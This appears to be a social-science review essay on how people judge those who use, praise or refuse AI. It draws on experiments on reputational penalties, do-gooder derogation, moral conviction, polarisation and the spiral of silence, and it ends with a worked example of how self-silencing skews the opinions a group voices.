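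Workers switched to the AI's answer on 30.5% of images when this was private and on 26.2% when the specialist could see it. Accuracy was 79.1% in the private group and 76.4% in the visible group. The visible group spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate, and the workers were no better at spotting the AI's mistakes. When Almog randomly cancelled 14% of the switches in the private group's results, accuracy fell to about the level of the visible group. Being watched therefore lowered accuracy about as much as rejecting some of the AI's advice at random would have.

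Image concerns explain only part of the reluctance to use the AI. Workers would have scored about 85% if they had followed it every time. Those in the visible groups scored 8.6 points below that, and those whose choices were private scored 5.9 points below. The 2.7-point difference means that visibility accounts for a little under a third of the visible groups' shortfall. The rest must have other causes, such as overconfidence.

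Almog's model shows how a worker might knowingly give a worse answer. Let *p* be the worker's confidence in their first answer and *κ* the chance that the AI is right. A worker who cares only about accuracy should switch to the AI's answer whenever *p* is below *κ*. If the evaluator penalises switching, the threshold drops to *κ* − *λ*, where *λ* is the penalty measured in lost accuracy. With *κ* at 0.85 and *λ* at 0.10, the threshold is 0.75, so a worker who was 80% sure of their first answer would keep it, even though the AI was more likely to be right.

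The workers themselves marked others down for relying on AI. Almog rehired some of them and asked those from the visible groups to rate the records of 20 others, with pay that depended on choosing accurate partners. Each percentage point of accuracy raised a worker's score by about one point, and each percentage point of AI reliance lowered it by 0.36. Taking the AI's advice three more times therefore lowered the score slightly more than giving one wrong answer (3 × 0.36 = 1.08). In the model, a *λ* of 0.36 would lower the threshold from 0.85 to 0.49, so a worker who expected this penalty should keep an answer that was barely better than a coin toss.

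Some of this penalty could be sensible. Suppose two workers each end up with 80% of their answers right, one after changing answers on 10% of the images and the other after changing them on 40%. The first was probably right more often unaided, which an evaluator might see as a sign of skill. But the second job came with the same AI, so unaided skill should have counted for less than in a job without it.

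One of Almog's two visible groups also learned that the specialist knew about the workers' strong records on Upwork. Almog expected this to ease their worries, but it made no difference. Several workers later said that the reassurance had raised the specialist's expectations, which they tried to meet by using AI less. Managers may therefore not solve the problem by telling employees how much they trust them.

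### Why people think less of AI users

Most proposed explanations start from attribution theory, which concerns how people explain one another's behaviour. If a student does well in an exam, a teacher may credit ability, hard work or easy questions. The more plausible one explanation is, the less weight the teacher gives the others. *Social Judgments of Generative AI Users*, a review from July 2026, uses the theory to organise research on AI users. It separates judgements of competence from judgements of warmth (qualities such as kindness and sincerity), and users' views of themselves from observers' views of them.

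The theory predicts that people give a worker less credit for a good result if AI could have produced it. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2024) call this "attributional ambiguity" in *Impressions of employees who use AI at work*, an earlier presentation of their results. *AI in the Workplace* (Hudspeth, 2025) provides more direct evidence from an experiment that varied how reliable the AI appeared to be. Managers gave the employee more of the credit for success when they thought the AI was unreliable, since an unreliable tool leaves more for its user to do. The AI's reliability made no significant difference to whom they blamed for failures.

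But ambiguity about who deserves credit should, alone, only make people less sure about a worker. An engineer who learns that AI helped write the code she is reviewing should lower her opinion of its author if the code is excellent and, if anything, raise it if the code is terrible. Ambiguity also can't explain why Reif's participants thought worse of AI users than of employees who had a coworker's help, because a coworker's help makes it just as unclear who deserves credit.

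Effort could fill that gap if people think using a chatbot takes less effort than asking a colleague. *A Costly Co-Pilot* found that differences in perceived effort accounted for all the damage to AI users' moral reputation. Niszczota and Grützner found that workers who used the model more seemed lazier (a correlation of 0.49), and that deciders who thought a worker lazier destroyed more of the bonus (0.43). Both results fit this explanation, but neither team controlled how much effort participants perceived. Participants who already disliked a worker for using AI may have called the worker lazy to be consistent, which Niszczota and Grützner acknowledge could have produced their correlations.

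Most of these experiments can't easily separate doubts about ability from doubts about effort, because participants who think a worker lazy usually think the worker incompetent too. Almog partly separated the two. After the image task, his workers chose one compliment to appear in their public feedback on Upwork. When the feedback wouldn't mention AI use, 57% wanted it to say that they worked hard, 31% that they were skilled and 12% that they had confidence in their own judgement. When they expected it to show whether they had used AI more than average, the share choosing confidence rose to 26% and the other two fell, though hard work remained the most popular choice. Many of them, then, feared looking as if they couldn't trust their own judgement. The instructions may have encouraged this fear by reminding workers that heavy reliance on AI could worry future employers.

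In judgments of people who use AI for personal messages, authenticity matters more than effort or ability. Few people would think a man incompetent because he had help with his wedding vows. In *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025), participants read a message from a man called John, some with a label saying that AI had helped to write parts of it. They saw labelled messages as weaker evidence of his moral character. This suggests that John gets less credit for a kind message if it has the label. By the same reasoning, a cold message with the label should harm his reputation less, so AI help might protect someone who has to send bad news.

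Suspicion of dishonesty is the weakest candidate for a general explanation, because people are penalised even when they admit to using AI. The University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* reports that disclosure itself lowers trust, and the participants in Claessens's studies penalised people who were open about using AI for personal messages. Suspicion of dishonesty does fit the slightly harsher treatment of workers who claimed not to have used AI. In Niszczota and Grützner's experiment, heavy users who reported their own use also lost slightly less than those whose use was simply visible, which may mean that people give a little credit for candour.

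These explanations can all be true at once, and their relative importance probably varies with the task. Saved effort seems to matter most for a counting exercise with a bonus, ability for professional work, and authenticity for an apology.

The consequences can be small even where researchers find them. In *Observer Perceptions of GenAI Use and Interpersonal Trust*, published in July 2026, AI use predicted slightly lower ratings of warmth (a standardised coefficient of −0.11) and competence (−0.12), which in turn predicted trust (0.47 and 0.32). AI use therefore lowered trust through these two impressions by about 0.09 standard deviations (0.11 × 0.47 + 0.12 × 0.32), a difference most people wouldn't notice between two colleagues. But repeated slights may add up. *How Employee–AI Collaboration Influences Coworkers' Helping Behaviour* reports that employees who worked closely with AI got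 less help from coworkers, who saw them as dependent on it.

### No penalty, and sometimes a reward

Not every experiment finds a penalty. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) gave 254 people a story of about 200 words and told each of them that a human had written it, that AI had written it, or nothing about the author. The label made no difference to the average ratings. With about 85 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, so it rules out a large penalty but not a small one. Participants who thought more effort had gone into a story enjoyed it more, even among those who believed that AI had written it. Participants who liked AI were more willing to recommend stories labeled as AI-written. But the participants were rating fiction, and a reader can enjoy a story without thinking better of the person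 who used AI to write it.

Many AI users escape the penalty because nobody suspects them. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) examined whether people had become more sceptical of written messages now that AI could have produced them. According to Dolan (2026), in *People remain "blissfully ignorant" of AI use in everyday messages*, recipients judged senders harshly if they knew that AI had written the message. Recipients who were told nothing assumed that a human had written it and formed a good impression of the sender. By contrast, deciders in the emoji experiment were suspicious of people who claimed not to have used AI, but those deciders encountered AI use in nearly every decision. People apparently become suspicious when something reminds them of AI, which gives undetected users an advantage over those who admit using it.

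AI users did better than non-users in two of Reif's comparisons, when the task clearly suited AI and when the person hiring used it often. Niszczota and Grützner likewise found that people who used language models more regularly increased their punishment less as a worker's reliance on one grew. Knowing a lot about the models, or being keen on technology in general, made no such difference.

If so, the penalty should shrink as more people use AI, and American chatbot use grew by about half between 2024 and 2026. But nobody has randomly assigned evaluators to become regular users. Early users may have taken up AI because they saw nothing wrong with it, in which case people who start because their employer insists may keep judging others as before. People may also hold others to a stricter standard than themselves. PsyPost's *Study reveals a double standard in how we view AI-assisted communication*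 describes research from 2021 and 2022 in which people had different expectations for their own use of AI in messages and for other people's. Almog's workers had all used AI in the first job but still marked down others for relying on it.

The dates of the experiments also matter because judgments of AI users may have changed as the technology improved. When Niszczota and Grützner designed their task, many language models still struggled to count emojis, so they had to pick grids that Gemini had got right. Reif's participants judged AI users in or before early 2025, when systems were much less capable than those of late 2026 and fewer people relied on them at work. Today, an engineer who wrote everything by hand might seem more slow than diligent. None of these teams has repeated the same experiment with comparable people over several years, so any claim that judgments have become harsher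 or milder is a guess.

*Inspired or entitled?*, published in October 2026, suggests that as AI becomes standard at work, coworkers may learn less about a person from the fact that they use it, and start responding to what that person achieves with it. Their reactions also depended on how closely their own work was tied to that of the person using AI. A teammate may benefit from a colleague's faster work, while a rival has to compete with it.

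### Use without an opinion

In all of these experiments, the researchers varied whether a person used AI, how much they used it, or whether anyone knew they used it, but not whether they voiced a position on AI.

Participants may still have assumed that the person held an opinion about AI. Someone who reads that a colleague uses AI every day might infer that the colleague approves of the companies behind it or doesn't mind what it does to illustrators' jobs. Part of the apparent penalty for laziness could then be a penalty for a view that the colleague never expressed. This would fit the finding that people who don't use AI are the harshest judges, although unfamiliarity with AI could also explain it. An experiment could separate the two penalties by describing someone who uses AI because her manager requires it and who says that she wishes she didn't have to. Her reluctance should improve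 her ratings if evaluators object to what they think she believes, but not by much if they mainly object to the effort she saves.

The comparison group raises a similar problem. The people described as working without AI don't give a reason, so readers may assume that they never thought of using it or didn't need to. They are very different from a colleague who refuses to use AI because she thinks it is wrong and tells the rest of the team why. The engineer who wrote code without AI was rated more competent, but hadn't criticised anyone. If the engineer had added that people who use AI should be ashamed, the reviewers who use it themselves would have been rating someone who had insulted them.

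## What research on moral stands and polarisation predicts

No published experiment seems to have randomly varied whether an ordinary person speaks for or against AI and then measured how others treat that person. *Social Psychology in the Age of AI* (2026), the programme of a one-day meeting of the European Association of Social Psychology, lists 18 talks, none of them about how people judge someone who praises or condemns AI. Their subjects include why people punish AI systems and whether they trust a chatbot more if it shares their politics. One talk is about the reputation of people who use AI. Its 402 participants found it less acceptable for a scientist to hand research tasks to a language model than to a PhD student, and they trusted the scientist less with future projects.

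Experiments on AI policy don't fill the gap either. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked respondents to choose between pairs of regulatory proposals that differed in purpose (safety or innovation), author (governments or technology firms) and reach (national or international). The choices show which rules people want, but not what they think of someone who campaigns for them. Predictions about AI's critics and supporters therefore have to come mostly from research on other disputes, and some may prove wrong when tested.

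### Candidates with a position on AI

The study closest to the missing experiment is about politicians. In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank. They asked each respondent to imagine that their district's Democratic or Republican candidate had taken one of three positions: making AI companies liable for harm to children, limiting states' power to regulate AI, or speeding up permits for power plants that serve data centres. They randomly assigned both the party and the position. Respondents then said whether the position made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate.

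Candidates of both parties gained support by backing liability for harm to children. Backing limits on states' power to regulate AI hurt Republican candidates in the states that Donald Trump had won most heavily, where even his own voters disliked the idea, but not in other states. Faster permits put off Democratic voters and divided Republicans. Toscano and Stone conclude that there are "absolutely no pro-AI positions that are winners", which goes further than their results, because they also report that Republicans in Democratic states favour Republican candidates who would limit state regulation. They tested only two positions friendly to the industry, and many people who admire AI would support the one critical position, liability for harm to children. The institute had publicly warned against limiting state regulation before it ran the survey.

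Voters judge candidates partly by the laws those candidates might pass. That concern doesn't apply to a colleague who praises AI over lunch, so these results are weak evidence about whether people lose friends or work over what they say about AI.

The survey also included statements by public figures, with the names removed. Among voters, 38% agreed and 18% disagreed with a passage by Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, about the benefits of faster scientific progress. They split 32% to 31% on a passage in which the investor Marc Andreessen called developing AI a moral obligation. But 60% agreed with Pope Leo XIV that the builders of AI must cultivate moral discernment, so moral language alone doesn't explain the difference. The pope was making demands of AI companies, whereas readers could take Andreessen's obligation to include them.

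### Why people resent someone who refuses

A person who refuses on principle to do what others do can seem to criticise them without saying anything. Suppose an illustrator turns down a job because the client wants AI-generated drafts. Her refusal implies that taking it would be wrong, and a colleague who took a similar job may expect her to think badly of him. If he decides that she is self-righteous, he can still think of himself as a decent person. Psychologists call this reaction do-gooder derogation.

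*The Rejection of Moral Rebels* (Monin, Sawyer and Marquez, 2008) tested the idea in four studies, three of which used a detective game. *Resenting moral rebels* (Reinhart, 2017) describes the version in the last study. Participants read about three burglary suspects, two white and one black, and the descriptions pointed to the black man, who had a criminal record and no alibi. After accusing him, participants saw a form from a supposed fellow participant, who had either made the same choice or refused to choose because they found the task offensive. Participants then rated how much they respected this person and how much they would like them as a friend or work partner.

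People who had accused the black suspect liked the participant who had done the same more than they liked the rebel. In the largest study, with 117 men, the difference was about 0.6 standard deviations, according to Replication Index's *Estimating Reproducibility of Psychology (No. 43)*, a critical review. Monin and colleagues found that disliking the rebel was statistically linked to expecting the rebel to reject people who had gone along with the task. The dislike did not appear when participants first wrote about a trait or value that mattered to them, presumably because they felt less need to defend themselves.

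These studies were small, and their results have not replicated well. In a replication with 75 people recruited online, the obedient participant scored 0.98 and the rebel 0.27. The difference, about half a standard deviation, was in the same direction as before, but with only 48 people in the comparison it could have been chance (*p* = 0.097). An 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size would have required about 140 people. Monin objected that the replication used a short online question instead of an eight-minute written essay about personal values. This is a fair objection to the test of the essay's effect, but not to the comparison between the obedient participant and the rebel, for which nobody wrote such an essay. FORRT's *The rejection of moral rebels*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, records two attempts, both as failures. The effect may well be real, but it is probably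 smaller than the original studies suggested.

### Vegetarians and the judgement people expect from them

For *Do-Gooder Derogation* (2011), Minson and Monin asked 47 meat-eating students for three words that came to mind about vegetarians, and 47% gave at least one negative word. Nearly all of these students gave a word about character, such as "self-righteous" or "annoying". On a seven-point scale of morality, the students rated vegetarians 0.32 points above meat-eaters, but they expected vegetarians to see a gap of 2.89 points. The more moral superiority a student expected from vegetarians, the more negative the student's words were (a correlation of −0.52). The study didn't examine whether vegetarians really judge meat-eaters so harshly.

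To find out whether the expected judgement causes the hostility, Minson and Monin had 255 other meat-eating students rate vegetarians on ten traits. Some students first said how moral they thought vegetarians would consider them, while the rest answered that question afterwards. Answering it first made the ratings 0.17 points worse on a seven-point scale, about a third of a standard deviation, though the average stayed slightly on the favourable side of the midpoint. The effect is modest, but no vegetarian had said anything to these students, and someone who tells colleagues that AI is theft gives them more to resent.

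The students who thought about the judgement first also defended meat-eating a little less, averaging 4.92 compared with 5.15 for the other students. People may put down a critic and still accept some of the criticism. But the other students answered the questions about meat straight after imagining what vegetarians thought of them, so they may have been defending themselves more strongly than usual. The difference could also be due to chance.

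Georgia Tech has compared people who avoid AI with vegans because some of their reasons are similar, such as objections to how a farm treats animals or how a company obtained its training data. If the comparison holds, who resents a colleague for refusing AI will depend on what causes the resentment. In the detective game, participants had just done something that may have made them uneasy. If resentment depends on unease, it will be strongest among people who dislike AI and use it anyway, like some of the artists in the Jiang survey, while contented users will not mind. Minson and Monin point out, however, that most people have eaten meat since childhood with few qualms. If expecting to be judged is enough to cause resentment, contented users will resent the colleague too. An experimenter could test these explanations by asking people whether their own use of AI bothers them before introducing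 someone who refuses to use it.

### Who admires a refusal

Bystanders have no conduct of their own to defend. In one of the 2008 studies, with 60 participants, some people made a speech against their own beliefs and then rated someone who had either done the same or refused on principle. They preferred the person who had made the speech, while people who hadn't made a speech themselves preferred the person who refused, by 0.72 standard deviations. In two detective studies that included such observers, the difference in their ratings could have been due to chance. The evidence that bystanders don't share the participants' dislike of the rebel is therefore stronger than the evidence that they admire the rebel.

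Wellman, Mayer and colleagues (2016) describe conflicting research on how people react to moral objectors at work. Some of it suggests that objectors can earn their colleagues' approval by reaffirming shared values. A reporter who refuses to publish AI-written articles in a newsroom that has always insisted on human authors is defending the newsroom's rule. In a marketing agency that drafts everything with chatbots, colleagues would see the same refusal as a judgement on them.

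Replication Index predicts that people who have rebelled will prefer others who rebel. Some evidence from young adults and adolescents supports this. They generally think well of a morally rebellious peer, especially if they are inclined to rebel themselves. People can also respect someone who irritates them. The students in the vegetarian study used many rude words for vegetarians but still thought them somewhat more moral than meat-eaters.

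Refusing to use AI earns no moral credit from colleagues who don't recognise it as a moral stand. Downes and Mines (2026) complain in *There's nothing irrational about resisting AI* of a widespread belief that people who avoid AI are afraid of it or don't understand it. If colleagues take a woman for a technophobe, her refusal probably won't make them feel guilty, but they won't admire her principles either.

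### From disagreement to social distance

Do-gooder derogation explains hostility toward critics of AI better than hostility toward supporters. Much praise of AI is practical, and telling people "you'll fall behind without it" suggests that they are foolish, not immoral. Minson and Monin cite research in which people flattered themselves more about their morality than about their competence, so an insult to their competence may hurt less than one to their morality. When artists shun a colleague who praises image generators, a more likely reason is that their opposition is a moral conviction.

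In 2005 the psychologists Skitka, Bauman and Sargis published four studies on whether moral conviction has effects beyond those of a strong opinion. The more people saw an issue as a matter of right and wrong, the less they wanted someone who disagreed with them as a friend, or even as the owner of a shop they used. They also sat farther away from such a person. Groups that discussed a moralised issue were less cooperative and had more trouble agreeing on a procedure for settling it. These patterns remained after the researchers accounted for how extreme, certain and important people's opinions were. But the researchers measured moral conviction rather than assigning it at random, so some other factor may make people both quick to moralise and quick to avoid others.

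The same pattern would hold for AI if moral opponents of AI wanted more distance from its supporters than practical opponents do. A researcher could measure how strongly people oppose AI and how far their opposition is moral, then ask whether they would share an office with a supporter, recommend one for a job or stay friends with one. Researchers would also need to ask supporters the equivalent questions to find out whether people who moralise the benefits of AI avoid its critics as much as critics avoid them.

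### When an opinion becomes an identity

Affective polarisation, the dislike of people on the other side, doesn't require political parties. After Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, many people came to think of themselves as Leavers or Remainers. The political scientists Hobolt, Leeper and Tilley found that these identities cut across party lines and produced about as much prejudice and stereotyping as party loyalties did.

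For a similar divide to form over AI, people would need not only strong opinions but also a sense of belonging to a side. They would have to attribute good qualities to their own side and bad ones to the other, and treat people on the two sides differently. Brexit favoured this because voters all had to choose between the same two answers on the same day, and the argument continued for years afterwards. "AI", by contrast, covers many separate disputes, and Americans often give a middle answer when pollsters offer one.

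Researchers would also have to separate dislike of someone's view of AI from dislike of the party that the view suggests. They could describe people whose party and view of AI vary independently. Suppose a Democrat who opposes AI gave these ratings on a feeling thermometer, where 100 is warmest:

| Person described | Opposes AI | Supports AI |
|---|---|---|
| Democrat | 75 | 60 |
| Republican | 45 | 30 |

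In this invented example, the respondent is 30 degrees cooler toward Republicans and 15 degrees cooler toward supporters of AI, whatever their party. If the researcher had asked only about "AI supporters", the respondent might have pictured Republicans, and the rating would have combined the two dislikes. The descriptions should also state whether the person uses AI and how often they talk about it. Otherwise the ratings could reflect the social evaluation penalty for using AI, or the dislike of political talk that Klar and colleagues found when they asked about future in-laws.

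*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) contains a short measure in which people say whether their party identity is connected to their core moral beliefs, whether they would want to stop seeing a friend who turned out to belong to the other party, and whether the other party behaves in ways that their own could never understand. Researchers could adapt it for supporters and opponents of AI, but nobody seems to have published results from such a survey.

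### How moral arguments harden positions

Kodapanakkal, Brandt and colleagues (2022), in *Moral frames are persuasive and moralize attitudes*, tested how arguments against new technologies affect readers. In three experiments, Americans read a neutral description of a crime-surveillance system or a hiring algorithm. Some also read that the technology was harmful, unfair or a threat to freedom, others read that it was expensive and inefficient, and a third group read only the description. Participants then reported how much they supported the technology and how closely their position was tied to their beliefs about right and wrong.

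The table gives differences from the neutral description in standard deviations.

| Technology and number of people | Argument against it | Support | Moral conviction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime surveillance (2,151) | Harm | −0.44 | +0.24 |
| | Loss of liberty | −0.42 | +0.16 |
| | Cost and inefficiency | −0.43 | −0.10 |
| Hiring algorithm (1,590) | Harm and unfairness | −0.44 | +0.22 |
| | Cost and inefficiency | −0.46 | −0.15 |
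| Hiring algorithm (1,015) | Harm and unfairness | −0.78 | +0.55 |
| | Cost and inefficiency | −0.67 | −0.20 |

Moral and practical arguments reduced support by similar amounts. Moral arguments also made people see the issue more as a matter of right and wrong, while practical arguments made them see it less that way, although the decrease for surveillance (−0.10) could be due to chance. Moral arguments produced more anger and disgust in the two hiring experiments, which may partly explain this difference.

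In the last experiment, participants also played a game for money with someone who held the opposite opinion. They chose among six policies, from full use of the hiring algorithm to none, and reached a deal only if both players picked the same one. People who had read the moral argument conceded 0.16 standard deviations less than those who had read the neutral description. This difference is small enough that if we paired people at random from the two groups, the reader of the moral argument would be the one who conceded less in about 55% of pairs. Practical arguments didn't measurably change how much people conceded, compared with the neutral description.

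The participants also judged two managers who agreed with them about the algorithm, one who refused to compromise and one who was willing to make concessions. Readers of the moral argument were less willing to work with the flexible manager than readers of the practical argument were, by 0.25 standard deviations. They were slightly more willing to work with the uncompromising manager than people who had read only the neutral description, but the difference from readers of the practical argument could have been chance. Because the participants were judging people who hold a position on an AI tool, these results are more relevant to speaking for or against AI than most research on AI users is. They suggest that moral argument can make people less willing to work with moderates on their own side.

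Kodapanakkal and colleagues tested only arguments against technology and measured their effects soon after people read them. The moral arguments also made people more certain of their position and made it more important to them, so moral conviction may not be the only reason they conceded less. It is not known whether a moral argument *for* AI, such as a duty to cure disease sooner, would have the same effect.

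### Genetically modified food and vaccines

Moral opposition to a technology can persist without becoming partisan. Scott and colleagues found widespread absolute opposition to genetic engineering in the United States. Yet in a 2016 Pew survey, about four in ten Republicans and four in ten Democrats said genetically modified food was worse for people's health than other food.

Opinion on childhood vaccination did divide by party. In 2019, about eight in ten Republicans and a slightly larger share of Democrats told Pew that children should need vaccinations to attend public school. By 2023 the Republican share had fallen below six in ten, while the Democratic share had hardly changed. Between those surveys, party leaders fought over Covid-19 vaccines and whether the government could require them, and many Republicans seem to have extended their objections to older vaccines. The parties never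 fought comparably over genetically modified food. The vaccination case shows that a long period of agreement does little to prevent a later split, though the comparison can't prove that leaders caused the difference, because the pandemic changed much else.

AI currently lies somewhere between the two. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey of about 6,000 adults in the United States and Canada. The researchers sorted people into four groups by their beliefs about AI's effects on jobs, prices and product quality. People who saw AI as a threat wanted policies to delay or stop job losses, while optimists preferred retraining and education. These beliefs correlated with party preferences, and the researchers warn that politicians could exploit the divide. But party is still a poor guide to what an individual American thinks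 of AI, so voicing a view on it does not yet reveal much about how a person votes. If party leaders took clearly opposed positions, listeners would infer more, and they would extend some of their dislike of the other party to AI's critics or supporters.

### What a critic can expect

Suppose a copywriter tells her colleagues that companies wrongly trained their AI on books without permission, and that she will not use it. Colleagues who agree should respect her more, especially if she loses work by refusing. The exceptions should be those who share her objection but use AI because a client insists, since her refusal is the most direct reproach to them. The result for the flexible manager suggests that she may also lose some goodwill, though probably not much, if she later accepts that AI is fine for formatting spreadsheets.

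In a team that likes AI and relies on it, a woman who refuses to use it on moral grounds should seem less likeable than a colleague who avoids it because it makes too many mistakes. Both disagree with the team, but only she implies that the others are doing wrong. If the team disliked the two equally, the expectation of moral reproach would be a poor explanation for the dislike. Some colleagues may respect her for acting on her beliefs but find her tiresome to work with.

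In an undecided group, people's reactions to her should depend on whether they use AI themselves. Those who don't are like the bystanders in Monin's studies and should think no worse of her, and perhaps slightly better. Those who use it without having thought much about it may feel accused. About half of American adults use chatbots, so most workplaces will contain both kinds of people. If she keeps returning to the subject, people should like her less, even those who don't object to her opinion.

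### What a supporter can expect

Suppose a copywriter tells his colleagues that AI has improved his work and that they should try it. A friendly group should welcome this, but he will probably gain less moral credit than the critic gains among her allies, because he risks nothing by praising a tool that everyone likes. This prediction is weak because none of the research on moral stands tested supporters of a technology among their own side.

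The AI supporter should do worst among people who oppose AI on moral grounds. They are likely to want distance from him, so he could get fewer recommendations or lose a friend, and telling them that AI saves time won't answer their objection. Listeners will also assume that he uses AI and may think he is lazy because of it. People with practical objections, such as poor accuracy, should judge him less harshly. It is unclear whether he would do worse among moral opponents than the critic would among enthusiasts, because that depends on how far enthusiasts treat their own position as a moral one.

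Among undecided people, modest claims about what AI is good for should do little harm to the advocate's standing, if the reaction to Altman's passage is any guide. Such a group may still be less welcoming than it looks, because Americans with strong feelings about AI are mostly against it, and a few strong opponents can shape how the whole group responds. If he tells his colleagues that they have a duty to adopt AI, he should expect some of the resentment that the critic meets among people who use it, because he would be reproaching them for how they work.

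## Why people stay silent and misjudge what others think

Someone who expects colleagues to resent their opinion can avoid the resentment by keeping quiet. If enough people do this, the opinions voiced in a group no longer match what its members think, and newcomers misjudge what everyone believes. Social scientists described several versions of this mismatch decades before the public debate about chatbots.

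### The spiral of silence

The German political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann published the theory of the spiral of silence in 1974. The AURA Lab, a research group at Southern Illinois University Edwardsville, traces the theory to a puzzle in the West German election of 1965. For months the two main parties were tied in voting intentions, but a growing number of people expected the Christian Democrats to win. Late in the campaign, voters moved toward the expected winner. Noelle-Neumann suspected that Christian Democratic supporters had spoken more openly than their opponents, which made their party look stronger than it was.

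In her account, people fear isolation, so they watch for signs of which opinions are gaining support. Those who think they are in the minority become less willing to speak, while those who think they are in the majority speak freely. Everyone then hears the minority opinion less often, so it seems rarer and more of the people who hold it fall silent. News media can strengthen this process when many outlets constantly repeat similar views, according to Montgomery College's *Spiral of Silence*. The theory applies mainly to subjects with a moral side, and it allows for a "hard core" who speak up however outnumbered they feel.

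An illustrators' forum could go through these steps without a single ban or insult. A member who likes image generators sees ten posts against them and none in favour, and decides not to post. Because that member stayed silent, the next one who likes them also sees ten posts against and none in favour.

### How much people hold back

Matthes, Knoll and von Sikorski's *The “Spiral of Silence” Revisited* (2018) combined 66 studies with more than 27,000 participants. It found a small correlation, 0.10, between thinking that others share one's opinion and being willing to express it. In a group where half the people feel outnumbered and half of all its members speak, that correlation would mean that 45% of those who feel outnumbered speak, compared with 55% of the others.

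The effect was no weaker online than offline. It was much larger, at 0.34, when people talked with family, friends or neighbours about issues that affect their own lives, such as unemployment. At that strength, 33% of those who felt outnumbered in the same imaginary group would speak, compared with 67% of the others. People apparently hold back most with those whose company they would miss. AI is such an issue for an illustrator who is losing commissions, but not for someone who has only read about it.

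These correlations might partly run the other way, because talkative people may assume that others agree with them. Matthes, in *Observing the „spiral“ in the spiral of silence*, addressed this by surveying the same people three times about unemployment, and found evidence that people's willingness to speak changes along with their perception of the climate of opinion. The role of fear is less certain. Oz, Shahin and Greeves (2024), in *Platform affordances and spiral of silence*, surveyed Americans about speaking out on systemic racism and found that fear of isolation mattered on Facebook, where users are more likely to know their readers, but not on Twitter.

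People who stay silent in person don't seem to speak up online instead. In 2013 Pew Research Center asked Americans how willing they were to discuss Edward Snowden's leak of government surveillance secrets. Of the 14% who were unwilling to discuss it in person, only 0.3% were willing to post about it on social media.

Zhao, Yang and Bernstein (2025), in *Mapping the Spiral of Silence*, asked 58 active members of twelve political forums on Reddit how likely they would be to post various opinions they held. They were likely to post 47.2% of the time when they thought most members agreed with them, and 27.9% of the time when they didn't. The researchers emphasise the 72.1% rate of silence on minority opinions, but the rate for majority opinions was 52.8%. Most forum members say little about anything, and feeling outnumbered accounts for at most 19 percentage points of the silence. The study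 also measured what participants predicted they would post, not what they actually posted.

Zhao and colleagues found that forum members were more willing to share a minority opinion in forums they considered diverse, and less willing where moderators removed more posts. The researchers had expected moderation to help by protecting people from abuse. Members may take the removals as a warning, or bitter arguments may both keep people quiet and require more moderation.

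### Pretence, error and politeness

People can mislead a group by staying silent, but also by misstating their preferences in public because of social pressure, which the economist Timur Kuran called preference falsification. In pluralistic ignorance, most members of a group misjudge what most members privately think.

The best-known evidence for pluralistic ignorance comes from surveys of Princeton students that Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller published in 1993. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), which reconstructs three of them, describes one in which 132 students rated their own and the average student's comfort with drinking on campus on an 11-point scale. They rated themselves as less comfortable than the average student. If they reported their own feelings honestly, they must have overestimated the average student's comfort as a group, because that is the average of everyone's own. In another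 survey, 94 students answered questions about a ban on beer kegs. Those who felt more out of step with their peers were less inclined to act on their opinion and felt more alienated.

Politeness differs from preference falsification. If a designer shows a colleague a poster made with AI, and the colleague dislikes it but says it looks nice, she is telling a white lie. She loses almost nothing by it, and the designer knows not to read much into it. But if she believes that using image generators is wrong and tells the whole department that she can't wait to use them, she is falsifying her preference. She gives up the chance to influence a decision she cares about, and others will think her enthusiasm is real. *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026) reports that Kuran drew a similar distinction, and notes that falsifying a preference leaves the person worse off.

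If most of the department also pretends to be enthusiastic and each person believes the others, the department is in a state of pluralistic ignorance. But pretence and error can occur separately. If everyone in an office knows the enthusiasm is an act, nobody is mistaken. And members of the illustrators' forum could badly misjudge one another even though nobody had said anything untrue.

Kuran argued that regimes that depend on such misjudgements can collapse suddenly once people learn how many others disagree. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) cites studies in which telling people what others privately believed quickly changed behaviour. One concerned Saudi Arabia, where most young married men supported women working outside the home but underestimated how many other men did. Such corrections don't always work as well. Carbon Brief's *Correcting climate ‘misperceptions’ may not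 boost climate action* describes research in which people underestimated common habits and overestimated rare ones. Some wrong guesses about other people therefore come from a general difficulty with estimating percentages rather than from what people hide.

### A worked example

In June 2026, Pew found that 52% of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI, 37% felt both equally and 9% were more excited. The rest of this example is invented. In a group of 1,000 people with the same split, 520 are concerned, 370 are mixed and 90 are excited. The other 20 gave no answer and don't take part in the discussion.

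Suppose that half of the concerned and half of the excited say what they think, but only a tenth of the mixed group do, because "it depends" seems hardly worth saying. Then 260 concerned, 37 mixed and 45 excited people speak up, so 76% of the 342 people who speak up are critical. The table compares this with groups in which one side feels pressured to keep quiet or encouraged to speak. Some rows don't add up to 100% because of rounding.

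| Situation | Concerned who speak | Mixed who speak | Excited who speak | Critical voices | Mixed voices | Enthusiastic voices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pressure on either side | 260 | 37 | 45 | 76% | 11% | 13% |
| Only a tenth of the excited speak | 260 | 37 | 9 | 85% | 12% | 3% |
| Only a tenth of the concerned speak | 52 | 37 | 45 | 39% | 28% | 34% |
| As above, but nine-tenths of the excited speak | 52 | 37 | 81 | 31% | 22% | 48% |

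Most of the distortion in the first two rows comes from people with mixed feelings saying little, not from fear. This alone raises the critical share from 52% of people to 76% of opinions voiced. Silencing excited people adds only nine points, because there were so few of them to begin with.

The fall from a half to a tenth is also far steeper than the average effect in the meta-analysis. A correlation of 0.10 would roughly imply that 55% of the concerned and 45% of the excited spoke, in which case 79% of those speaking would be critical. With the larger effect found among family, friends and neighbours, 84% would be.

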